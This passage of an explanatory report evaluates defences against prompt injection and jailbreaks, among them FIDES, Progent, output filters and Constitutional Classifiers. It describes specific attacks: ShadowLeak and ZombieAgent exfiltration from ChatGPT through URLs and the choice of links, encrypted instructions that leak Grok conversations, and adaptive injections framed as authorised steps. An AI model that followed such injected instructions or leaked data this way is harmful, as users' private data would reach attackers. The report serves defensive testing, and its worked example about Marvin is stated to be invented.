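The policy has to forbid the harmful action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a CaMeL-style email task in which the rule checks that the subject and body are trusted but accepts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The example is meant to illustrate labels, not to recommend a rule, but an attacker who got the quarantined model to return a different address would receive the message without breaking the rule.

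Costa and colleagues found that 21 AgentDojo injections succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched off, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. None succeeded when the rules were on.

The labels also have to be correct. For this test, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if AgentDojo ever placed an injection in it. This is a fair way to test whether FIDES enforces its rules, but a company has no list of the places an attacker will use. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that a deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A user can also paste a stranger's text into a request, and the system will treat that text as the user's own.

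Finally, a model that has read untrusted text must not decide the policy. The tests behind Progent's best-known results didn't meet this condition. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate across AgentDojo's test scenarios from 39.9% to 1.0%. But they automatically approved every policy change GPT-4o proposed, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore gave no protection in those runs, and the 1.0% depended partly on GPT-4o not proposing harmful permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent's policy updates.

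Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with the first policy fixed throughout, so that no untrusted text could influence it. The attack success rate was 2.5%, and the attacks that succeeded must have used calls that the policy allowed. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, the rate fell to zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address.

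All three guarantees also require every action to pass through the check. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

### Harm within the rules

Suppose the owner asks Marvin to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager. A stranger's text in one of the emails may get the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary. Marvin then sends it to the right person without breaking any rule on tools or recipients. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also requiring trusted content where it matters, but that requirement would rule out sending any summary of a stranger's email.

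The published success rates mostly exclude such attacks. Under AgentDojo's scoring, three injections succeeded against FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues reclassified all three. They reclassified results for reasons such as a rule having blocked the call, the policy allowing the action, or the attack having changed only text. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks that make an agent recommend a different hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop them. These exclusions are consistent with the stated threat models, but such an attack could still lead a user to book the wrong hotel.

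Private data can also leak through the agent's choice of action. Suppose the agent opens a certain public web page only if its owner's private notes mention a merger. The page's address contains nothing private, but whoever runs the page can learn from the visit that the notes mention a merger.

FIDES doesn't prevent this. Its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, requires that if two starting states of the stored data look the same to an outsider, they still look the same after any sequence of actions the agent might take is applied to both. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of that sequence. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would stop an agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

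Even a blocked action can leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a version of the two-model pattern with CaMeL-style labels, in which an attacker who can see the details of refused requests can learn about private notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool was harmless in that example.

### A second team attacks Progent

Fixed rules are harder to manipulate than a model, but until recently most evidence for these designs came from static attack sets. Shi and colleagues did try three adaptive attacks on the model that updates Progent's policy, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer.

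They used the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo environments, paired each with every attacker goal there, and ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. It targeted the assumption that the policy writer can tell a real requirement of the task from an attacker's claim. These are the average ASRs:

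| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but it lowered utility and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which an attacker could have used instead. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the new wording was less persuasive to the agent, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as Progent's protection.

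The sample is also small. The Slack environment has 40 cases, made from eight user tasks and five attacker goals, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a fall from about four successful attacks to about two. The three runs gave similar results, but repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the defence would do on others. The office suite adds nothing to the comparison, because the undefended agent ignored every injection there and could carry out only three of the six attacker goals even when asked directly.

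Narisetty and colleagues didn't try a gradient attack, or one that uses only calls the policy already allows. The second omission matters more for Progent, because such an attack doesn't have to change the policy. They describe the result as preliminary and say it doesn't establish that defences of this kind are harder to beat. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

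### Zero leaks through an output filter

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three made-up secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacker model try to extract them through direct prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters off.

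In each round the attacker model sent ten messages, and a program scored the replies from 0 to 1 by how much of the system prompt they contained. Each secret in a reply added 0.3 to its score. The five best messages and the pattern of the chatbot's replies guided the next round. The researchers tested nine configurations, from no defence to all the defences combined, in more than 20,000 attacks.

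Defences that looked good after 25 rounds failed later. Attacks reached a score of at least 0.9 after 39 rounds against a filter on the user's messages, 49 against security rules in the prompt, 84 against delimiters around the user's text, 247 against ranking the system prompt above the user's text, and 277 against repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt. Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks. This filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, and Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on it.

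The filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact strings. A reply that spells a secret with spaces between the letters, encodes it or describes it in other words would get past the filter and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation near the end of the paper. The count of zero therefore mostly confirms that the filter blocks exact strings, and secrets could still have leaked in other forms.

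The attack program wasn't rewarded for finding such replies. Its score came from the same exact matching, so every message scored zero with the filter on, and the program had no basis for choosing the best ones. PISmith had the same problem against RAISED. A fairer test would reward the attacker for recovering a secret in any form, perhaps by asking it to submit the secret at the end. The study also tested only single messages and didn't report how often the filter blocked legitimate replies.

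The number of attacks is unclear. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, three for each of the two configurations with the filter, or 30,000 in total. With no leaks in 15,000 independent attempts, the leak rate would be below 0.02% by the rule of three. That bound would apply only to exact copies extracted by this attacker.

The other defences also did better than the study's headline suggests. When Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.1. An exact copy of one secret would have scored 0.3, so none got out in that run. This was a single run with one attacker, but the result doesn't fit the claim that every defence without the filter eventually broke.

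Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The paper advises companies to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have checked their defences. Its advice not to put secrets in prompts is much easier to accept, because a separate program can hold an access token and use it when needed, and a model that never receives the token can't reveal it in any encoding.

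### Certificates for text

Rules on tool use don't help against a jailbreak whose only goal is a harmful reply. Stopping such a jailbreak requires judging whether text is harmful, and some researchers have tried to prove that an attacker can't change that judgement.

The idea comes from image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter classify many copies of an image with random noise added, then take the most common answer. Let p₁ be a lower limit on how often that answer appears, p₂ an upper limit for any other answer, and σ the amount of noise. The answer can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than

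R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, then R is about 0.64. The attacker could change 100 pixel values by just under 0.064 each without affecting the answer. The certificate covers every change within that distance and none beyond it.

Text has no similar measure of small changes in meaning. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This is plausible for the odd token strings that GCG produces, but a persuasive story still works with a few typos.

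*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker disguises it by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. Deleting those tokens one at a time eventually leaves the request alone, which the filter will flag.

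This takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the method has to try every possible combination. For a prompt of n tokens with up to d insertions, the number of checks is

Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to d,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. With 100 tokens and only three insertions, this is already 166,751. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

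The certificate applies only to harmful requests that the filter already catches in their plain form, and only up to a limited number of added tokens. If a jailbreaker rewrites the request as a scene for a novel, deleting a few tokens won't restore the original wording. The same is true of the injections in Nasr and colleagues' study that resembled routine office notes and beat filters.

### Theoretical limits on filters

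*LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov and colleagues, proves that some problems in filtering text by its meaning have no complete solution. If a model can write programs, no filter can correctly decide for every program whether it will do something forbidden. This follows from a classical result in computer science and assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. A model may also be able to encode its reply so that the user can recover the meaning but the filter can't. A user may also be able to split a forbidden request into parts that are each acceptable.

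*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Sarah Ball and colleagues, proves that for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that a filter can't tell from harmless ones if it uses much less computing power than the model it protects. One way is to hide the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

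These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee that a filter that uses little compute will recognise every harmful request. They don't measure how often a particular filter will fail, or show that ordinary attackers will find the failures. A filter could also reject everything it can't read, though it would then block some legitimate encoded text. The results don't apply to a rule that Marvin may send mail only to addresses its owner has typed, because code can check an address without understanding the message.

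## Whether a defence that can be broken is worth having

When code can't enforce a rule, as with most jailbreaks, developers rely on trained refusals and filters. A determined attacker can usually get past both, and security researchers disagree about how much these defences are worth.

Critics argue that a breakable defence isn't security, because the underlying weakness remains and anyone who finds a way around the defence can share it. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, a news article from August 2026, compares guardrails to a rail that a road engineer puts beside a dangerous bend instead of banking the curve.

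Supporters reply that attackers have limited time and money. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. Cutting p from 40% to 5% raises that average from 2.5 attempts to 20, so each success takes eight times as much time and money, and some attackers will give up or look for an easier target. Failed attempts may also alert the defender.

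Both sides have a point, but the value of a breakable defence depends heavily on how many successes an attacker needs.

### One success or many

Suppose a filter halves the chance that an injection works on Marvin, from 10% to 5% per attempt. A competitor wants one confidential contract from Marvin's owner and can make 100 independent attempts. The filter lowers the chance of at least one success from 99.997% to 99.4%, which is almost no help. Now suppose a fraudster sends one email to each of 100,000 people who use Marvin. The same filter cuts the expected number of victims from 10,000 to 5,000.

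If L is the damage from a success and the attacker makes k attempts, the expected loss is

L · [1 − (1 − p)^k] if the first success does all the damage, and

L · k · p if every success does the same damage again.

Reducing p lowers the second loss proportionally, but the first loss hardly changes until p is well below 1/k. To keep the competitor's chance of getting the contract below 10%, the filter would have to reduce p to about 0.1%.

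Other harms require one attacker to succeed many times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with a non-expert who wants help making a chemical or biological weapon. This person would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. If a jailbreak worked half the time on each of eight questions, independently, an attacker who asked each question once would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight answers. The paper therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. A defence that leaks some answers but stops universal jailbreaks could still prevent much of this harm.

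### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They had language models generate training examples from it and used these to train two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some did extract harmful information.

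That early version refused many more requests than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the early version, so the result may not apply to the practical one.

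Attackers later found universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four that got the model to answer all eight questions in a new test with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The people who found them said they had needed 27 hours on average. The attacks exploited the assumption that a harmful prompt or reply looks harmful even without the rest of the conversation.

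Attacks of this kind can also make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Someone building a weapon would get worse advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests somebody could find an attack that harms the model's abilities less.

Anthropic replaced the prompt filter with one that judges each reply together with its prompt. Later versions use two stages to save computing time, and the newest also has a probe, a classifier that uses the protected model's internal activations and needs very little computing time. In this table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

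| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the newest version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The version refused one request in 2,000, including any that deserved refusal, so its false-alarm rate was at most that. It used 3.5% as much computation as the oldest system.

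These results are good evidence that a filter can make universal jailbreaks hard to find without bothering many users, but weaker evidence that the newest version is the most robust. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

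### What an expert's time is worth

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides a comparison from outside the companies. The institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

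Progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the gains to engineering work, not to more capable models. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. In 2026 it needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

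Seven hours would put off a curious user but not a well-funded criminal group. It is also only the cost of discovery. Suppose a jailbreak takes F hours to find and c hours for each use, and people use it n times before the developer blocks it. The average cost per use is then

F/n + c.

If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and people use it 420 times, the discovery time averages one minute per use. Blocking it after 210 uses would double that average, as would making it take twice as long to find. Readers can therefore learn little about mass misuse from figures for expert hours unless the developer also reports how quickly it detects and blocks new jailbreaks.

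Supporters of breakable defences often add that real attackers rarely use researchers' methods. This is plausible, since someone who wants forbidden instructions can try a prompt from an internet forum before attempting anything harder. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak. But there seems to be little public data on how real attackers choose their methods.

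Automated attackers weaken this argument because they can reduce the need for skill. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attack programs such as GPT-Red can already match or beat people in some tests of prompt injection. Once such a program is available, an attacker mainly needs computing time and access to the target. A company can make attacks harder by closing accounts that make many failed attempts, unless the attacker practises on a private copy.

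### Delay and undefended models

A defence that only delays attackers can still be valuable if defenders use the time well. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". If safeguards on the most capable models keep a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available, governments and companies have longer to prepare for it. This is perhaps the best argument for a breakable defence against mass misuse, because it doesn't assume that the defence will last.

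Open-weight models limit how long safeguards can delay attackers, who can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and switch off any filters. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had similar cyber abilities to closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap is typical, safeguards on a closed model may delay cyber misuse by only a few months. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) predicts that more attackers will use models with no guardrails as more people run models locally.

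Prompt injection is different because the attacker can't choose the victim's model. A stranger who wants to get mail out of Marvin has to get past whatever model and defences Marvin's owner uses, even if unprotected models are available elsewhere. Making injection harder therefore stays useful for longer, but only against attackers who don't think the data is worth the extra effort.

### What a second filter adds

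Defence in depth means using several defences so that one can stop what another misses. Sharma and colleagues compare their filters and model to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The comparison works only if no attack can get through every layer.

Suppose that two filters each stop 90% of attacks, and that the system blocks anything either filter flags. If their failures are independent, the second stops 90% of what the first missed, and 1% of attacks get through. If they fail on the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through. For two filters that each miss a share m of attacks, with a correlation of ρ between their failures,

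P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m · (1 − m).

With m at 10%, even a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that gets through from 1% to 3.7%.

Failures can be correlated just because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose two filters both catch every attack in an easy half, and each independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each filter stops 90% of attacks overall. Together they miss 4% of the hard attacks, or 2% of all attacks, which is twice the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

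Some systems with two filters work differently. A cheap filter screens everything, and a more expensive one checks only what the first flags. An attack then gets through if either filter misses it:

| Arrangement of two filters that each stop 90% | Independent failures | Failures on the same attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the text | 1% get through | 10% get through |
| Block only if both filters flag it | 19% get through | 10% get through |

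Anthropic's two-stage systems use the second arrangement, which saves money and reduces false alarms. To avoid missing attacks, Anthropic makes the first stage flag far more than the system finally blocks. In the newest version, the first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. A buyer told that a product has two layers should therefore ask what happens when only one of them detects an attack.

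A tester can check whether two filters fail independently by running both on the same set of attacks and counting how many get past both. The attacks should all work on the unfiltered system, since it doesn't matter if a filter misses text that would have failed anyway. If each filter misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks and the failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 60 do, the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, even though it misses only 10% of the whole set. The tester should also count shared misses for each kind of attack, because a good average can hide one kind that gets past both.

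In a related test, Cunningham and colleagues compared the suspicion scores that different classifiers gave each attack in about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked Anthropic's filters. The probe's scores matched a language-model classifier's less closely than two language-model classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with the better of those two classifiers also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe probably helps because it uses the protected model's activations, while the other classifiers process the text separately.

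This is useful evidence that different kinds of filter fail on different attacks. But agreement across all the attacks doesn't measure how many misses the classifiers share, because it includes attacks that every classifier catches easily. The attack set was also static, so a tester should count the shared misses on attacks optimised against the whole system.

### Two fixes for ChatGPT

The history of one ChatGPT leak shows how a narrow patch can fail. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI about ShadowLeak, an indirect prompt injection against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A malicious email could make the agent send private data to an attacker by adding it to a web address, without the user clicking anything. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI told Radware in September that it had fixed the problem. Radware (2025) announced the vulnerability on 18 September.

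Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) explains that OpenAI's fix restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them. The model could no longer add a name or any other data to an address, even if told to.

On 26 September, eight days after its announcement, Radware reported a variant that got past this restriction. An agent can reveal private data through its choice of which addresses to open, even if it leaves each address unchanged, as with FIDES and Claude's web tool. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on the assumption that unchanged addresses are safe.

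Radware also got around a restriction on ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using this memory after reading a connected account, such as the user's email, in the same conversation. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and read the account afterwards.

OpenAI fixed the new vulnerability on 16 December, almost 12 weeks after the report. By January 2026, ChatGPT no longer opened links from emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This fix is broader because it limits where the agent can go, not just how it writes an address. Data may still leak if an attacker can see visits to a page in the index.

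The first fix had some value because it stopped the published attack and probably caused ordinary users little inconvenience. But it delayed Radware's researchers by a few weeks at most, and anyone who believed that OpenAI had closed the whole class of leak was wrong for months. Most of this account comes from Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, though the company that handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports reproduced the second attack.

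*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* predicts that this cycle of patches and new attacks will continue indefinitely, as it has with SQL injection. Safer defaults have still made SQL injection much rarer. Language models have no equivalent fix, but developers can restrict where an agent may send data.

### An attack that Grok's filters could not read

The security company Adversa AI reported a different data leak to xAI in June 2026. When a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, the page could make Grok send the current conversation and details about the user to an attacker. The attacker encrypted the instructions on the page, so they looked harmless to a filter. This broke the assumption that the model acts on the same text the filter inspects.

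Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports that about 40% of 20 attempts to make Grok leak data using encrypted instructions succeeded. Most of the others failed because Grok made mistakes in decrypting the instructions, not because a defence detected the attack. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes and leak data more often. Judging the filters by the 40% success rate would therefore overestimate how much protection they provide.

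A second filter of the same kind wouldn't help, because neither could read the encrypted text. Adversa AI (2026) recommends restricting tool calls whose details come from fetched or decrypted content, and tracking where that content came from. These system-level checks would be a more useful second layer because they don't depend on recognising the attack.

Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, and xAI had not answered two reminders that month. A related attack on Gemini had become much less successful over the summer, but the researchers don't know whether Google changed its filters, its model or both.

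### When a filter makes people less careful

A breakable defence can do harm if its operator trusts it too much. Suppose the operator of an agent installs the PIGuard filter and then lets the agent make payments as well as read invoices. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard roughly halved the success rate of the best attack, from 58.6% to 28.0%. If the ability to make payments more than doubles the damage a successful attack can do, the operator is worse off, even though the filter works as well as it did in the tests.

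More generally, suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate from p₀ to p₁, while new access raises the damage per success from L₀ to L₁. The expected loss per attack rises if

L₁/L₀ > p₀/p₁.

The operator may not notice this, because vendors rarely publish p₁ for an adaptive attacker. An operator who relied on PIGuard's static result of zero would think that no amount of new access could outweigh the protection.

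It is harder to say how often operators make this mistake. In eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, Radware's Pascal Geenens warns that companies let agents into sensitive systems without being able to see how the agents interpret untrusted content. The concern is reasonable, but it comes from a vendor and doesn't show that filters led companies to grant this access.

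Developers face the same risk on a larger scale. Sharma and colleagues say they want safeguards to allow the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities. That could benefit many legitimate users, but a developer that overestimates its safeguards may release a model it would otherwise have restricted. After the UK AI Security Institute found its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked, although the model was already available to the public.

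False assurance is a reason to describe a filter accurately, not to remove it. An operator can decide what an agent may do as if there were no filter, then add one to reduce the remaining risk. If Marvin's owner couldn't afford a fraudulent payment, Marvin shouldn't be able to make payments without approval, whatever the filter's published success rate.

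## How to test a mitigation claim, step by step

Even an owner who treats a filter as an extra precaution needs to know how much it helps and what it costs. Suppose a vendor offers Marvin's owner a filter that "blocks 99% of 1,000 known injections". The vendor, the filter and all the results for Marvin in this example are invented. A tester could check the claim in nine steps:

1. Write out the claim so that a result could contradict it.
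2. Fix the threat model.
3. Measure the system without the defence.
4. Attack the assumption that the defence depends on.
5. Raise the attack budget until success levels off.
6. Add human attackers.
7. Check the successes by hand.
8. Measure utility with and without the defence.
9. Report the results at every budget, not just one.

### Turning the vendor's sentence into a claim

The vendor counts the texts its filter flags, but the owner cares whether private mail leaves the account. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testing against clear product specifications should come before testing against abstract ethical principles. A specification for Marvin could be that it never sends the owner's mail to an address the owner hasn't approved.

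The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* includes similar advice. A developer can turn a line from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.

It helps to set a pass mark before seeing any results. Marvin's owner decides that the filter is worth having if it at least halves the share of scenarios in which private mail gets out and lowers utility by no more than five percentage points.

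The owner next defines the threat model. Marvin is on sale to the public, so the owner assumes that an attacker has bought a copy with the same filter and practises on it. This attacker can put text in one incoming email, sees Marvin's replies and whether the filter removed the text, and can make up to 200 queries per scenario. The attacker can't access the weights of Marvin's model or the filter. The owner leaves out attacks that only make a summary misleading, so the test can't support any claim about them.

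### Marvin without the filter

The tester builds 100 scenarios, each containing a request from the owner, an email with a gap for the attacker's text, and a private message that the attacker wants. The tester confirms that Marvin can forward each message when the owner asks, then puts one injection from the vendor's list into each scenario. Four of the 100 attacks succeed without the filter, and none succeed with it.

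Without the filter, 96% of these attacks on Marvin already failed, so the filter could have prevented at most four successes. Even those four may have fallen in the unfiltered runs by chance. If the filter had no effect and four successes were spread at random among the 200 runs, all four would fall in the unfiltered half about 6% of the time.

The vendor's 99% may still be accurate, since a filter can flag texts that would have failed anyway.

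### Attacking what the filter assumes

The filter depends on injections looking different from ordinary mail, so the tester needs text that the filter accepts as ordinary and that still gets Marvin to forward the private message. An automated search can score candidate texts on both. The tester also runs the same search on Marvin without the filter, dropping only the part of the score for getting past the filter. If the tester put less effort into the unfiltered search, the filter would look worse than it is.

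An experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, suggests how much this step can change a result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of agents built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

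They developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured success on other office tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. Testing on different tasks matters if an attacker can't know what the owner will ask for. Marvin's tester could likewise develop each email against some requests and score it on others.

### Coding assistants as a cheap first test

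Before building a search, a tester can give the defence's code to an AI coding assistant and ask it to find an attack that works. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), a workshop paper, tried this with assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read the code, worked out the defence's hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language to exploit them.

The targets were Data Sentinel, MELON and the system-level defence DRIFT. The assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. This is a maximum, so it doesn't show how weak each defence is. But the method needs no gradients, special training or prize money, so a designer could easily try it before publishing a defence.

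If the assistant finds a working attack, the designer can fix the problem or narrow the claim before running a larger test. If it finds nothing, it may have refused to write attacks or misunderstood the code, so the designer should read its notes and go on to the next step. A working attack shows that a hole exists, even if a vendor objects that its claim covers only attackers who can't see the code, though those attackers might take longer to find the hole.

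Marvin's owner probably can't get the filter's code, but newer automated attackers, such as the program Ma and colleagues released in 2026, work without it. A tester can add any new attack to the program as a starting text or a short description of the attack's strategy. Ma and colleagues think attacks run by this kind of program are easier to repeat than those by Nasr and colleagues, which often needed a person's help.

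Deep and colleagues also ran their automated attacker against three models with their default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. Another option is DTap. Ma and colleagues say it has its own red-teaming agent and more than 50 simulated environments that copy services such as PayPal and Google Workspace. The agent concentrates on the software around the model, so it would be less useful for comparing add-on filters.

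### Raising the budget

Marvin's tester now runs the full search. A scenario counts as broken if the attacker gets the private message out at least once. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios the search breaks as the number of queries rises:

| Queries allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken without the filter | Scenarios broken with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 8 |
| 70 | 51 | 23 |
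| 150 | 59 | 42 |
| 200 | 60 | 45 |

The last 50 queries broke only one more scenario without the filter and three more with it, so success has nearly levelled off. The remaining scenarios may still be vulnerable to attacks the search hasn't found, so the tester should restart the search from different texts before stopping.

At 200 queries the filter has cut the success rate from 60% to 45%, a fall of 15 percentage points. If the two sets of results are independent samples, the 95% interval for this difference is

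0.15 ± 1.96 · √(0.60 · 0.40/100 + 0.45 · 0.55/100),

or about 1 to 29 points. The filter probably helps, but the benefit could be very small.

The tester can do better by comparing results scenario by scenario, since both searches used the same 100. Suppose that 40 scenarios broke both times, 20 broke only without the filter, and five broke only with it. The interval would then be

0.15 ± 1.96 · √(20 + 5 − 15²/100)/100,

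or about 6 to 24 points. The owner wanted the filter to halve the success rate, which would take a fall of 30 points. The tester should publish the results for each scenario so that others can repeat this calculation.

Among the broken scenarios, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 20 to 70. At one cent per query, the median cost of a successful attack rose from $0.20 to $0.70, which would deter almost no one.

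These medians exclude the scenarios that the search never broke. The search broke half of all 100 scenarios within about 70 queries without the filter, but fewer than half within 200 queries with it. Comparing only successful attacks can therefore underestimate how much a defence delays an attacker.

### Adding people and checking the successes

Human attackers may find a disguise that the search never tries. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends choosing people who have the skills for the task, are independent of the developer, and have no incentive to fail. They should also know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. If they have less time than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access or splitting the task into easier parts.

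Marvin's tester hires two people experienced in prompt injection and gives each a day with the filter on and a day with it off. To make up for the short time, the tester lets them see the filter's scores, which a real attacker couldn't see. They break no scenario that the search had missed, so the totals stay at 60 and 45.

If only two people have tried to break a mitigation, their failure is weak evidence that it works, since the people who beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition were a large group. CAISI recommends such contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, particularly for models that already resist known attacks. The owner of a single assistant can't organise a contest with hundreds of participants, but a vendor with many customers might be able to.

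The tester then reads the record of every successful attack. The checking program had counted 47 broken scenarios with the filter on. In two of them, Marvin had saved a draft addressed to the attacker but never sent it, which left 45. Reading the records from the runs without the filter removed no successes.

The tester should also check some of the failed attacks. If Marvin had crashed or run out of time in ten scenarios, the program would have counted these as successful defences, so the tester should run them again.

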